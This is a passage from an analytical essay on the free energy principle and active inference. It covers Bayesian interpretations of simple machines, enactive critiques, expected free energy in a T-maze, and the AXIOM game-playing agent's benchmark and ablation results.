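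Someone who accepts that conclusion has to weaken the meaning of "infer" until it covers a governor, and then we learn less than we seemed to from the statement that the brain infers. However, a description can apply to everything and still be useful. Newton's laws fit both governors and brains, and they are informative because a physicist can measure the masses and forces in advance and then predict a motion, such as the governor's hunting, that might have turned out differently. Baltieri and colleagues, by contrast, chose their precision and learning rate to reproduce an equation that engineers already had.

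Seth and colleagues say that a governor is a model of its environment from an outside observer's point of view, but does not *have* one. They propose that the hypothesis that a system has a model is warranted if it leads to testable predictions nobody would have made without it. This suggests a way to separate useful applications from trivial ones. The governor fails this test, while some models of the brain could pass. But the test depends on the results of each hypothesis, so it doesn't provide a general condition for which systems infer.

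### When a machine can count as a reasoner

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, look for such a condition. They begin with a machine, which has a set of internal states y, receives inputs s, and moves to a new state y′, perhaps at random. An interpretation assigns to each state a belief q(h | y) about some hidden quantity h, and adds a model p(s | h) of how the inputs depend on it. In the simplest case, where h never changes, the interpretation is consistent if

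$$q(h\mid y') = \frac{q(h\mid y)\,p(s\mid h)}{\sum_{h'} q(h'\mid y)\,p(s\mid h')}$$

whenever input s can take the machine from y to y′. In words, the belief assigned to the new state must be the Bayesian posterior of the belief assigned to the old one. Whether a given interpretation passes depends on how the machine works, so the question has a definite answer that one can check by measurement.

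One of their examples is a counter that goes up by 1 for one kind of input and down by 1 for the other. Suppose the inputs are tosses of a coin that lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, with each equally likely at the start. If the counter goes up for heads, a count of k corresponds to odds of $3^k$ to 1 in favour of the 75% coin. A count of 1 means a 75% probability that it is the 75% coin, and a count of 2 means 90%. Updating from 75% by Bayes' rule after another head gives exactly 90%, so the interpretation is consistent.

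The same counter could also be interpreted as holding beliefs about the two bags of marbles in the first section, if someone returned each marble before the next draw. The odds would then be $4^k$ to 1. Nothing in the counter determines whether the beliefs are about bags or coins, or how much confidence a count of 2 represents. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that a machine can have several interpretations without its workings determining which is correct, though they leave open whether its history or its designer's purpose could. The beliefs may also be false, because the condition does not restrict the real source of the inputs, which could be someone tossing a fair coin.

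The condition excludes many machines. If an input can take the machine from state y to either of two states, both must carry the same belief, since there is only one correct posterior. In a finite machine where any input can take any state to any other, every state must therefore carry the same belief, and the interpretation is trivial. The only exception is an input to which the model gives zero probability. Bayes' rule does not define a posterior in that case, so any new belief is allowed.

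The heater also passes a more general version of the test, in which the hidden quantity can change. Suppose its belief moves in small steps, with each new m equal to 0.8m + 0.1s + 2. For a reading of 16, the belief still settles at 18. The best estimate would follow exactly the same rule if the room's temperature wandered at random around 20, keeping nine tenths of its distance from 20 at each step, and the thermometer had a suitable amount of noise. This model leaves out the heater's own effect on the room, but the condition permits false models.

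Noise inside the machine has the opposite effect. If random disturbances could take the heater's belief from any value to any other, only trivial interpretations would remain, assuming that the result for finite machines extends to continuous ones, as Virgo and colleagues expect. A noisy nervous system would therefore probably fail a test that a noiseless counter passes. Virgo and colleagues suggest developing a similar condition for approximate inference, but do not know whether the free energy principle can take this form. They add that their theory covers only reasoners, and that to count as an agent a machine would need an interpretation in terms of deliberate action, and possibly goals. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) applies Bayesian interpretation to a principle from control theory about the models that a regulator must contain.

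### Inert, active and strange particles

Friston and his co-authors try to make the description more selective by sorting the things it covers. Friston and colleagues use the word "particle" for anything with internal states and a Markov blanket, of any size, and distinguish several kinds:

- An inert particle has no active states, so its internal states cannot affect the outside.
- An active particle has active states.
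- A conservative particle is an active one whose own states are almost free of random noise, which they suggest may be true of all large objects.
- A strange particle is a conservative one whose active states do not directly influence its internal states, so that it has to infer its own actions from their effects on its senses.

They illustrate the last kind with a fish. An observer sees the fish as hunting for food. On their account, the fish believes that it moves through the water in a way that fortunately brings food to its mouth, and its muscles make this belief come true.

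They hold that this scheme rules out panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind. If an inert particle (their example is the interior of a black hole) did infer anything, its inference could not be observed from outside, so they restrict claims about mind to active particles.

The definitions make an ordinary warm stone an active particle, although one would hope to find it among the inert particles too. After a day in the sun, the stone's interior warms its surface, and the surface warms the evening air. If we divide the surface into two thin layers, the outer layer counts as sensory because it touches the air, and the inner layer counts as active because it responds to the interior and to the outer layer. The stone is not a strange particle, since its inner layer directly heats its interior.

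The heater also has the causal structure of a strange particle, which is further up the scale, because its power affects its belief only through the room and the thermometer. The remaining requirement is that the history of internal states should determine a belief about the outside and about the particle's own actions. The heater meets it if the noise in its parts is negligible, because one can then work out every past thermometer reading from the history of m. A heater with three variables can therefore be a strange particle, a type that Friston and colleagues say may be apt for describing sentient behaviour.

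They might reply that a heater's model covers only the next moment. They distinguish particles that respond by reflex from those whose models extend far into the future, which they associate with curiosity and planning. But they say they are deliberately vague about the timescale, and the four definitions set no threshold. A model that compares possible futures does at least make different predictions from a heater's, so planning is a better place to look for a difference than the blanket.

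### Self-maintenance

Other critics think that all these conditions focus on the wrong property. According to the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that grew out of theoretical biology, an agent has to produce and maintain itself. Its central concept is autopoiesis, which Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced as the defining property of living things. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, define an autopoietic system as one whose processes regenerate the network of relations that makes them possible, and whose network marks itself off from its surroundings as a distinct unit.

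A cell makes the enzymes that make its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. A governor regulates an engine but does not make its own parts. A foundry cast its balls, and a mechanic replaces its bearings. A heater does not make its pipes either, even if they would burst in a freezing room and the heater therefore depends on keeping the room warm. Checking whether the equations for temperature or speed descend a free energy does not show where a system's parts come from.

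Friston claimed in 2013 that his argument about the soup accounted for autopoiesis. Di Paolo and colleagues answer that he relied on a loose analogy between a system that stays in a steady state and one that produces itself. They add that a Markov blanket is not the process by which an organism distinguishes itself. They trace a similar idea to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who suggested in 1962 letting any large system settle down, dividing it in two, and calling one half "organism" and the other "environment". The organism would then seem remarkably good at surviving whatever the environment did to it. Similarly, either the engine or the governor can be called the agent.

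Di Paolo and colleagues' deeper objection is that a theory that assumes a steady state cannot describe how organisms develop. A steady state has fixed probabilities, and the equations behind it have fixed variables and parameters. As organisms develop, they change which variables matter, what constrains them and even the laws that govern their behaviour. What a person can perceive and do depends on that person's history.

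The newer mathematics answers part of the objection. Friston and colleagues use blankets over whole histories, which do not require a steady state. They still assume that the forces on the system stay constant over the period under study, and leave slower changes to a separate treatment. That assumption seems reasonable for a few seconds of reaching or looking, but less so for growing up. Di Paolo and colleagues say they have no proof that the theory can never accommodate development, and they do not object to using active inference to analyse particular data.

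In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) turn the enactive idea into a set of distinctions. They think returning to a preferred state is too permissive a criterion for agency, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats meet it, as cells do. A thermostat's preferred state comes from its user. Citing the philosopher Kathryn Nave (2025), they add that free energy descriptions alone cannot identify which systems produce the boundaries that give those descriptions biological meaning. This also weakens Friston's old contrast between the cell membrane and the candle flame, because a membrane loses and replaces its material just as a flame does, and its capacity to do so is a large part of what makes the cell alive.

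López-Díaz and Gershenson define four properties that people often run together:

| Property | Definition | Does a thermostat have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system regenerates the constraints that keep it going, while matter and energy flow through it | No |
| Goal-directedness | The system tends to keep itself viable | No, it keeps a room at its user's setting |
| Agency | The system uses anticipation of its own making to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings | No |
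| Open-endedness | The system can change the variables and norms that define its future viability | No |

The answers in the last column follow from the paper's definitions. Not every system acquires the four properties in the same order. The paper treats Markov blankets and active inference as tools for modelling such systems, not as the source of agency. It also holds that experiments should be able to refute a claim that a system is an agent, for instance by disrupting a process and observing whether the system rebuilds it. The paper's condition for agency is much more selective than having a Markov blanket, and it may exclude a machine that learns and plans well but relies on people to build and repair it. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether "agent" means something that acts intelligently or something that acts for its own sake.

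Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese argue in *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) that it is too soon to declare the enactive approach and the free energy principle incompatible. Designers have found it hard to give machines an animal's ability to respond to what is relevant in a situation. On the enactive account, things matter to an animal because it has to keep itself going. But the enactive approach has few formal tools, and Kiverstein and colleagues think active inference can supply them by modelling how a system sustains its own patterns of perception and action. They also think the free energy principle needs the enactive account of why anything has meaning for a system. Van Es and Kirchhoff similarly propose building autonomy into the Markov blanket in *Between pebbles and organisms* (2021).

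This division of labour seems workable, provided the models include what the critics say is missing. A free energy model of a cell would need variables for the production and decay of the membrane, and the range of "expected" states would have to depend on whether the cell can keep making the membrane. One could then damage the membrane in the model and in a real cell and compare how each recovers. The equations for the heater and the governor have no such variables because they treat the machine's parts as permanent.

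## A maze with a cue

A room heater acts on the difference between its prediction and its latest reading, and never compares possible futures. An agent that plans has to compare them, and in active inference it does this using expected free energy. The standard example is a T-shaped maze with food in one of the two upper arms and a cue in the lower arm that shows which one. The agent can guess an upper arm straight away, or use a move to read the cue first.

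### The maze as a generative model

Modellers write the maze down as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard form for problems in which an agent has to act without seeing everything that matters. The process has these parts:

- The hidden state x consists of the agent's location, which it knows, and the context, meaning which arm is the good one. Both contexts are equally likely, and the context stays fixed during a trial.
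- The observation y is what the agent perceives. The good arm gives food 90% of the time and the bad arm 10%. The cue always shows the true context, and the centre of the maze shows nothing about it.
- The transitions specify how actions change the hidden state. Here each action takes the agent to the place it chooses. Entering an arm ends the trial.
- The preferences are a probability distribution $\hat p(y)$ over observations. Up to a constant, $\ln \hat p(y)$ is +2 for food, −2 for an empty arm, and 0 for anything else.

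In *Active inference and learning* (2016), Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues simulated a rat in a similar maze, which Friston's group had introduced a year earlier. The good arm had food 98% of the time, and the log-preferences were +3 and −3. The rat had two moves per trial and could not leave an arm once inside. After the first couple of trials, the food stayed on the same side. The rat read the cue first for about 20 trials, then became confident enough about which side the food was on to go straight to it.

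### Two forms of expected free energy

Let q(y | u) be the agent's prediction of what it will observe under a plan u, and q(x | u) its prediction of the hidden state. Expected free energy is

$$G(u) = -\sum_y q(y \mid u)\ln \hat p(y) \;-\; \sum_y q(y \mid u)\, D_{KL}\big(q(x \mid y,u)\,\|\,q(x \mid u)\big).$$

The first sum is the negative of the average log-preference. The second is the information gain, the average distance between the agent's beliefs before and after the observation. The agent seeks a low G, so it looks for plans that bring preferred observations and change its beliefs.

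An equivalent form is risk plus ambiguity:

$$G(u) = D_{KL}\big(q(y \mid u)\,\|\,\hat p(y)\big) + \sum_x q(x \mid u)\,H[p(y \mid x)].$$

Risk is the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is how noisy the observations are, measured as their average entropy H once the hidden state is known. The two forms agree because information gain equals the total unpredictability of the observations minus the part due to noise.

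Suppose the agent looks one move ahead. In either arm it expects food half the time, so the average log-preference is zero. Finding food or not would raise its confidence about the context from 50% to 90%, an information gain of $\ln 2 - 0.325 = 0.368$ nats. The cue also has an average log-preference of zero, but it reveals the context with certainty, a gain of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats.

| First move | Average log-preference | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
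|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either arm | 0 | 0.368 | −0.693 | 0.325 | −0.368 |
| Cue | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Stay in the centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(A divergence cannot really be negative. The risks in the table leave out the constant that makes the preferences add up to 1, which would add 2.354 to every risk and every expected free energy without changing their order.)

The agent therefore reads the cue first. In most versions of the theory it only tends to do so, choosing a plan $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\gamma G(u)}$, where the precision γ represents the agent's confidence. It would pick the cue 34% of the time with γ = 1 and about 93% of the time with γ = 10.

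An agent can also be unsure about its model. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes information gain about hidden states, about the model's parameters and about its structure. A rat that did not know how often the good arm gives a reward would gain information about a parameter by trying the arm. In active inference, information gain about parameters is called novelty.

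### Planning for reward alone

An agent that cares only about food could use the same log-preferences as its rewards. If it looks one move ahead, the arms and the cue are all worth 0, so it has no reason to read the cue. If it looks two moves ahead and takes into account that it will act on what it reads, it expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 from reading the cue and entering the arm it indicates, compared with 0 for guessing, so it reads the cue even though it doesn't value information for its own sake.

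What this planner needs is a value for its beliefs as well as for its location. If b is the probability it gives to the left arm being the good one, the best arm is worth

$$V(b) = 1.6\,|2b - 1|,$$

which is 0 at b = 0.5 and 1.6 at certainty. Any cue that is better than chance raises the average of V. A cue that is right 60% of the time, for instance, is worth 0.32.

The one-step expected free energy agent would ignore that cue and guess which arm to enter. A cue that is right 60% of the time has an information gain of 0.020 nats, much less than the 0.368 from entering an arm. The agent reads the cue first only if the cue is more reliable than the arms, that is, right more than 90% of the time. Looking further ahead corrects the mistake, as it does for the reward planner.

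The two planners differ most over useless information. Suppose the maze also contains a notice with one of five equally likely messages, all unrelated to food, and the agent's model includes the message as a hidden state. Reading the notice gains $\ln 5 = 1.609$ nats, but the reward planner would ignore it. An agent that minimises expected free energy and has two moves would read the cue and the notice and never enter an arm, even if it plans ahead correctly, because the 1.609 from the notice is slightly more than the 1.6 it expects from the food.

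Whether information outweighs food depends on the scale of the preferences. Friston and colleagues point out that utility and information are both measured in nats here, so the size of a preference has a definite meaning. If the designer doubles the log-preferences to +4 and −4, the notice needs at least 25 equally likely messages to keep the agent away from the food. The balance between curiosity and appetite thus depends on numbers the designer chose, although the theory's supporters often present it as something the formula resolves.

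Expected free energy does at least distinguish information from noise. A screen that shows a new random picture at every moment is unpredictable, but it reveals no hidden state, so its information gain is zero.

It can be reasonable to value information that has no present use, because an agent may not be able to foresee its later tasks. Computing the exact value of information also requires planning over every belief the agent might come to hold, which soon becomes intractable. Information gain is easier to compute and can be used instead. An observation is worth making if it lowers the expected loss of the agent's final decision by more than the penalty for making it. In *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026) show that this reduction equals the information gain when the decision is a probability forecast scored by its surprisal. For other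 decisions the two can differ, as they do with the notice.

### The origin of the formula

The usual argument for expected free energy is a reductio ad absurdum. If agents minimise free energy, they must expect to keep doing so, because an agent that expected otherwise would choose plans that raise free energy. So they should choose the plans with the lowest future free energy.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that the argument does not determine which quantity counts as free energy in the future. They take the ordinary formula, apply it to a later moment, and average over the observations that the plan is likely to produce. The result, which they call the free energy of the future, differs from expected free energy in one place:

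$$F_{\text{future}}(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(x \mid y) - \ln \hat p(x,y)\big], \qquad G(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(x \mid u) - \ln \hat p(x,y)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the predicted states and observations, and $\hat p(x,y)$ is the generative model with the preferences built in. The free energy of the future contains the belief the agent will hold after the observation, as ordinary free energy does, while G contains the belief it held before. The gap between them is the information gain:

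$$G(u) = F_{\text{future}}(u) - \text{information gain}.$$

So extending free energy into the future does not by itself produce curiosity. Expected free energy, G, contains the information gain because it is defined that way. Ordinary free energy is also never below surprisal, and the free energy of the future is never below the expected surprisal calculated from the preferences. The second problem is that G normally is below this expected surprisal, and an agent can lower G by gathering information without making its observations any less surprising.

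In the maze, an agent that minimises the free energy of the future is indifferent between the arms and the cue if its beliefs are exact, because both score 0. Millidge and colleagues make the stronger claim that such an agent would explore as little as possible, because they can expand the formula so that information gain appears as a penalty. With exact beliefs, however, the other term in the expansion contains the same information gain with the opposite sign, so the two cancel. The agent would avoid the cue only if the designer attached fixed preferences to the likelihood, which would leave the penalty in place. Ortega and Braun (2015), in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, had already suggested that such information terms can also be read as the costs of processing information.

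As a replacement, Millidge and colleagues propose the free energy of the expected future, the divergence between everything the agent predicts and everything it prefers:

$$F_{\text{expected future}}(u) = D_{KL}\big(q(x,y \mid u)\,\|\,\hat p(x,y)\big).$$

"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" recommends the free energy of the expected future as a largely straightforward substitute for expected free energy. The substitute keeps the information gain, reduces to ordinary free energy once the observation is known, and has an intuitive meaning, which is that an agent should make what will happen resemble what it wants. But it equals expected free energy minus the ambiguity, so in the maze it scores the cue at −0.693 and an arm at −0.368 − 0.325 = −0.693 as well. The agent loses its reason to read the cue first, because the new formula rewards the noise in the arms.

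In the doctoral thesis *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge (2021) generalises the point by dividing objectives into two families. An agent with an evidence objective tries to make its preferred observations as probable as possible, while one with a divergence objective tries to make the whole distribution of outcomes match a preferred distribution. Information gain comes from divergence objectives, which explains mathematically where curiosity can come from, but an agent's designer still has to decide which kind to use.

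Millidge and colleagues criticize the claim that the free energy principle requires expected free energy, not the use of expected free energy itself. An animal or a program may well seek information in the way the formula describes, but the principle alone does not imply that it will.

### Recovery from a modified model

de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, found a way to get expected free energy out of ordinary variational free energy. They leave the objective alone and change the generative model. Besides the usual predictions and the preferences, their model contains three "epistemic priors", with θ standing for the model's parameters:

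$$\tilde p(u) \propto e^{H[q(x \mid u)]}, \qquad \tilde p(x) \propto e^{-H[q(y \mid x)]}, \qquad \tilde p(y,x) \propto e^{D_{KL}(q(\theta \mid y,x)\,\|\,q(\theta \mid x))}.$$

These priors make a plan more probable if it leaves many future states open, a state more probable if it gives clear observations, and an observation more probable if it teaches the agent a lot about the parameters. Free energy contains the negative logarithm of every factor in the model. The three priors therefore contribute the negative entropy of the future states, the ambiguity and the negative novelty, which are exactly the terms that turn an average preference into expected free energy. Minimising the total gives

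$$q(u) \propto p(u)\,e^{-G(u) - C(u)},$$

where p(u) is the agent's prior over plans and C(u) is a complexity cost for imagining futures that depart from the model's predictions.

De Vries concludes from this result that choosing plans by expected free energy requires no principle beyond variational inference, given the right model. The theorem is correct, but much depends on what the model contains. In a later version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) acknowledge that they constructed the priors to produce this decomposition, not to express anything an agent might plausibly believe beforehand. Multiplying a model by $e^{-\text{cost}}$ builds any cost into it in the same way, so a designer who wanted an agent to like red doors could also express that preference as variational inference. The information gain, which Millidge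 and colleagues had found in the definition of the objective, now comes from how de Vries and colleagues define the model.

The epistemic priors are also unusual because they depend on the beliefs q that the agent is still working out. A computer has to search for beliefs consistent with the priors they generate, though the search converged reliably in the experiments of Nuijten and colleagues. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the priors to agents that learn several sets of parameters at once. It also adds a correction for planning, because choosing actions at random would otherwise lower an agent's free energy.

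The theorem also uses preferences over hidden states, whereas the maze above has preferences over observations. The maze shows that de Vries and colleagues are right to treat the two versions as distinct cost functions, although Millidge and colleagues call them mathematically equivalent. If the context is a hidden state, risk over states includes the agent's uncertainty about the context, which staying in the centre does not reduce. Staying there then scores −0.693, the same as reading the cue. The tie disappears if the modeller treats the context as a parameter, as Nuijten and colleagues do in their version of the maze, because the novelty term then favours the cue.

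### Tests of the modified model

In practice, the theorem lets engineers plan with general-purpose inference software. Nuijten and colleagues compared five methods on three tasks. One used free energy with the epistemic priors. Another used only the predictions and preferences, and a third added an entropy correction that stops the agent from counting on good luck. The other two were existing active inference methods: standard planning, which scores fixed sequences of actions, and "sophisticated inference", which searches a tree of what the agent would come to believe after each action.

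| Method | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy with epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Preferences only | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| Preferences with entropy correction | 52% | 17% | 89% |
| Standard expected free energy, fixed plans | 100% | 61% | Could not run |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | Could not run |

The percentages are success rates over 200 trials in each maze and 100 in DoorKey. In the T-maze, both methods without an information term always went straight to an arm and chose the correct one about half the time.

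The Reactivity Maze adds chance to the outcomes of moves. A parameter sets how reliably the agent's moves work, and a failed move puts it in a safe place worth 0.33. The right goal is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. A cue shows which goal is right, but leaving the cue puts the agent in a random position, so it must choose its next move based on where it lands. A fixed sequence of actions can't do this, so standard planning undervalued the cue, and the agent using it visited the cue in only 66% of trials. With epistemic priors, the agent learned a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state, and visited the cue every time.

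DoorKey is a small grid world in which the agent sees only the squares around it and has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The epistemic priors did not change the success rate, and the agent without them finished sooner, in about 27 steps on average compared with 31. Nuijten and colleagues explain that an agent sees the key and the door while moving around, so it needs no special trip to gather information.

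These results show that the information term works where a model without it would ignore a cue. They do not show that an agent needs the term, because none of the five methods maximised reward while planning over its own future beliefs. Such a planner would read the cue in the T-maze because it can use what it learns. In the Reactivity Maze it would get the highest possible reward, as the method with epistemic priors did, though it might need more computation.

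### Reinforcement learning and control as inference

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience to maximise the total reward it receives. Control as inference treats this as a probability problem. The modeller adds an imaginary observation, "success", whose probability rises exponentially with reward, and asks which actions are most probable given that success occurred. Active inference instead builds the agent's preferences into the distribution of observations it expects.

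An agent that conditions on success can be too optimistic, because it also infers that it will be lucky. In the maze, the weight of an arm is the average of $e^{2}$ and $e^{-2}$, about 3.76, while the cue has a weight of 1. If such an agent looks one step ahead, it therefore prefers guessing an arm to visiting the cue, as if the food were likely to be wherever it goes. The entropy correction in the experiments above addresses this problem.

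Here are the one-step scores of all these objectives, written as costs so that lower is better:

| Objective | Either arm | Cue | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | None |
| Control as inference, uncorrected | −1.325 | 0 | An arm |
| Free energy of the future | 0 | 0 | None |
| Free energy of the expected future | −0.693 | −0.693 | None |
| Expected free energy | −0.368 | −0.693 | Cue |

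Under some conditions the differences disappear:

- If every observation reveals the hidden state, ambiguity is zero. Expected free energy is then the divergence between predicted and preferred states, which engineers already minimise in a method called KL control.
- If, in addition, every plan has a certain outcome, expected free energy ranks plans by preference alone, like a reward maximiser.
- If the agent prefers no observation to any other, only information gain is left. Statisticians have used this criterion to design experiments since the 1950s.

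Friston and colleagues describe dynamic programming, the classic method for maximising reward, as a special case of active inference that applies when agents observe states without ambiguity. They add that this also requires dropping the risk and ambiguity terms and keeping only expected utility. Dropping these terms can change the agent's choice when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent sees every state clearly and can have either a certain meal with a log-preference of 0.5 or a coin toss between two meals with log-preferences of 0. A reward maximiser takes the certain meal. An active inference agent minimises expected free energy, which is −0.5 for the certain meal and −0.693 for the coin toss, so it gambles. It tries to match its outcomes to a preferred distribution, and the coin toss's mixture of outcomes matches that distribution better than the single certain outcome does. Multiplying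 the log-preferences by ten would make it choose the certain meal.

Friston and colleagues argue that information-seeking depends on beliefs, which change as the agent learns, so no value function of states can produce it, and they conclude that "one cannot learn to be curious". They are right about functions of states alone, but their argument doesn't apply to a function of beliefs, such as V(b) above. The 2016 paper itself mentions this solution and objects only that it can be too hard to compute. It also shows a simulated agent acquiring the habit of reading the cue by observing its own earlier behaviour. An ordinary reinforcement learner with a memory could presumably learn the same habit by trial and error, because "read the cue, then go where it points" is a good rule in every trial.

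Dutta and colleagues say it would be misleading to separate active inference sharply from reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner can receive a bonus for information, and an active inference agent can use a reinforcement learning algorithm to find plans. They cite Millidge and others, who found in 2020 that active inference and control as inference differ mainly in how they encode goals. They say Millidge repeated this in plain language in a 2024 retrospective, and emphasised that expected free energy gives exploration a more prominent place.

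Direct comparisons of performance have given mixed results. In the thesis, Millidge tested a deep-learning version of active inference against simple reinforcement learning programs on three standard control problems, with five runs of each. It did best at swinging up a jointed pendulum and at balancing a pole on a cart, though one rival learned faster at first on the pole task. A basic reinforcement learning method beat it by a wide margin at landing a simulated spacecraft. Because these tests compare whole programs, they don't isolate the contribution of the information gain. Measuring that requires removing the term from a working agent and leaving everything else the same, as was done with AXIOM, a program that learns video games.

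## AXIOM, a program that learns video games

AXIOM, a program that plays simple video games, has to learn how each game works while playing it, whereas the agent in the maze knew from the start how the maze worked. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues explain in *AXIOM* (2025) that most earlier active inference models were hand-made for a single task, and that they wanted one program that could learn many. The program comes from VERSES, an AI company with which Friston is affiliated.

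### From pixels to plans

AXIOM's generative model combines four mixture models. A mixture model represents data as coming from several clusters, called components, each with its own probability distribution.

- The slot model divides the picture into objects. Each pixel has two numbers for its position and three for its colour, and each object is a Gaussian cluster of pixels with a centre, a width, a height and a colour.
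- The identity model sorts objects into types by colour and shape, so whatever the program learns about one red car applies to other red cars.
- The transition model is a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding left. Each motion is a linear rule, $x_{t+1} = Dx_t + c$ plus noise, where x lists an object's position, velocity and other features.
- The recurrent model predicts which motion an object will follow next and whether the player will win or lose a point. It uses the object's position, velocity and type, the type and distance of the nearest other object, and the player's action.

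A ball in flight, for example, follows one linear rule until it meets the paddle, and then the recurrent model switches it to another.

As it plays, AXIOM adds a component for new data when even the best-fitting existing component gives the data a probability below a set threshold. It updates its beliefs once per frame by lowering variational free energy, without using a neural network or storing past frames. It does not use Markov blankets to find objects.

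Every 500 frames, AXIOM also looks for pairs of components in the recurrent model that it can merge without predicting rewards and motions any worse. Suppose the ball has fallen past the paddle at three places along the bottom of the screen, and the player lost a point each time. Each loss may have its own component at first. Merging them gives one wide component that also predicts a loss when the ball falls between those places.

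To choose an action, AXIOM imagines 512 sequences of 32 actions, runs each through its model three times, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. The score of a sequence is the average over the three runs of

$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{31} 0.99^{\tau}\,\big(\hat r_\tau + 0.1\,\widehat{IG}_\tau\big),$$

where $\hat r_\tau$ is the predicted reward and $\widehat{IG}_\tau$ is the predicted information gain about the parameters of the recurrent model. This is expected free energy with its sign reversed and two adjustments. The factor 0.99 makes later steps count for less, and 0.1 is a weight that Heins and colleagues chose. This weight sets the balance between reward and information directly, whereas in the maze the balance depended on the scale of the preferences.

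### Ten games

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games they made with the help of a language model. A player gains a point for a success and loses one for a failure. The researchers ran each program on each game with ten random seeds, for 10,000 steps per run, with one action per step.

The table compares AXIOM with two deep-learning programs known for learning from little data. DreamerV3 learns a neural-network model of its world, while BBF learns which actions lead to reward without modelling the game. Each entry is the mean and standard deviation of the total reward over the 10,000 steps. The last two columns are for versions of AXIOM, each with one part removed.

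| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain | AXIOM without merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate (fly between pipes) | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 | −71 ± 16 | −87 ± 12 |
| Bounce (table tennis) | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 | 8 ± 19 | 8 ± 3 |
| Cross (cross a busy road) | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 | −7 ± 3 | −34 ± 25 |
| Drive (avoid other cars) | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 | −32 ± 2 | −67 ± 3 |
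| Explode (catch bombs) | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 | 190 ± 16 | 165 ± 14 |
| Fruits (catch fruit, dodge rocks) | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 | 200 ± 20 | 141 ± 19 |
| Gold (collect coins, avoid dogs) | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 | 207 ± 17 | 45 ± 15 |
| Hunt (collect items, avoid obstacles) | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 | 216 ± 11 | 48 ± 13 |
| Impact (break bricks with a ball) | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 | 181 ± 72 | 197 ± 21 |
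| Jump (leap over obstacles) | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 | −43 ± 26 | −45 ± 5 |

AXIOM has a higher mean than both rivals in six games, with a very large lead in Gold and Hunt. It ties with the better rival in Aviate and Jump. Its mean is the lowest of the three in Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues write that it does at least as well as both rivals in every game. In Drive it trails BBF by 12 points, about five times the standard error of the difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. In Cross it trails DreamerV3 by 41 points, about three and a half standard errors.

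Heins and colleagues let BBF and DreamerV3 play Gold and Hunt for 100,000 steps to check that the games were not too hard for them. In Hunt, BBF eventually matched the performance AXIOM had reached after 10,000 steps, while DreamerV3 still played almost at random. Both programs learned to play Gold but levelled off below AXIOM.

AXIOM is also small, and its learning step is fast:

| Program | Parameters (millions) | Learning per step (milliseconds) | Planning per step (milliseconds) |
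|---|---|---|---|
| AXIOM | 0.3–1.6 | 18 | 252–534 |
| BBF | 6.47 | 135 | None |
| DreamerV3 | 420 | 221 | 823 |

The lower planning time is for 64 imagined sequences and the higher one for the 512 used in the main test. With 512, AXIOM needs about 0.55 seconds per step in total, roughly half as long as DreamerV3 but four times as long as BBF. At that rate 10,000 steps take about an hour and a half, although Heins and colleagues report about 30 minutes. They found no significant loss of performance with fewer sequences, so a faster version may play about as well.

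### Removing information gain

Without information gain, AXIOM's mean score rises in eight of the ten games. The rise is clear in Cross and Drive. In the other six it is at most about two and a half times its standard error, so some of these improvements may be noise. The score falls in Bounce, and slightly in Impact.

Heins and colleagues explain that many of the most informative events in these games are collisions that lose the agent a point, so an agent that values information seeks them out at first. In Explode, information gain drives behaviour only for the first few hundred steps, and then predicted reward does. They expect information gain to matter more in games where rewards are hard to find. This is plausible, but the results from these ten games don't show it convincingly.

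The best score for Cross in the table, −7, comes from the agent without information gain, which hit a few cars and then stopped trying to cross the road. A player who never moves would presumably score about zero, so the −7 is due more to not crossing than to skill.

Turning off merging in Cross helped for a different reason. When AXIOM merges components, all the uneventful steps up the road become one familiar event, so the information term favours hitting a new car, which is more informative. Without merging, each position on the road has its own component, so the same term favours the unvisited positions near the top and the agent heads for them.

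### What the success is evidence for

Without information gain, AXIOM plans only for reward, and it does at least as well as the full version in most of the games. Active inference's distinctive account of planning therefore can't explain AXIOM's lead. A defender could still call the reward-only version an active inference agent, because it learns by minimising free energy. But that is variational learning, a general statistical method that programs can use even if they plan only for reward.

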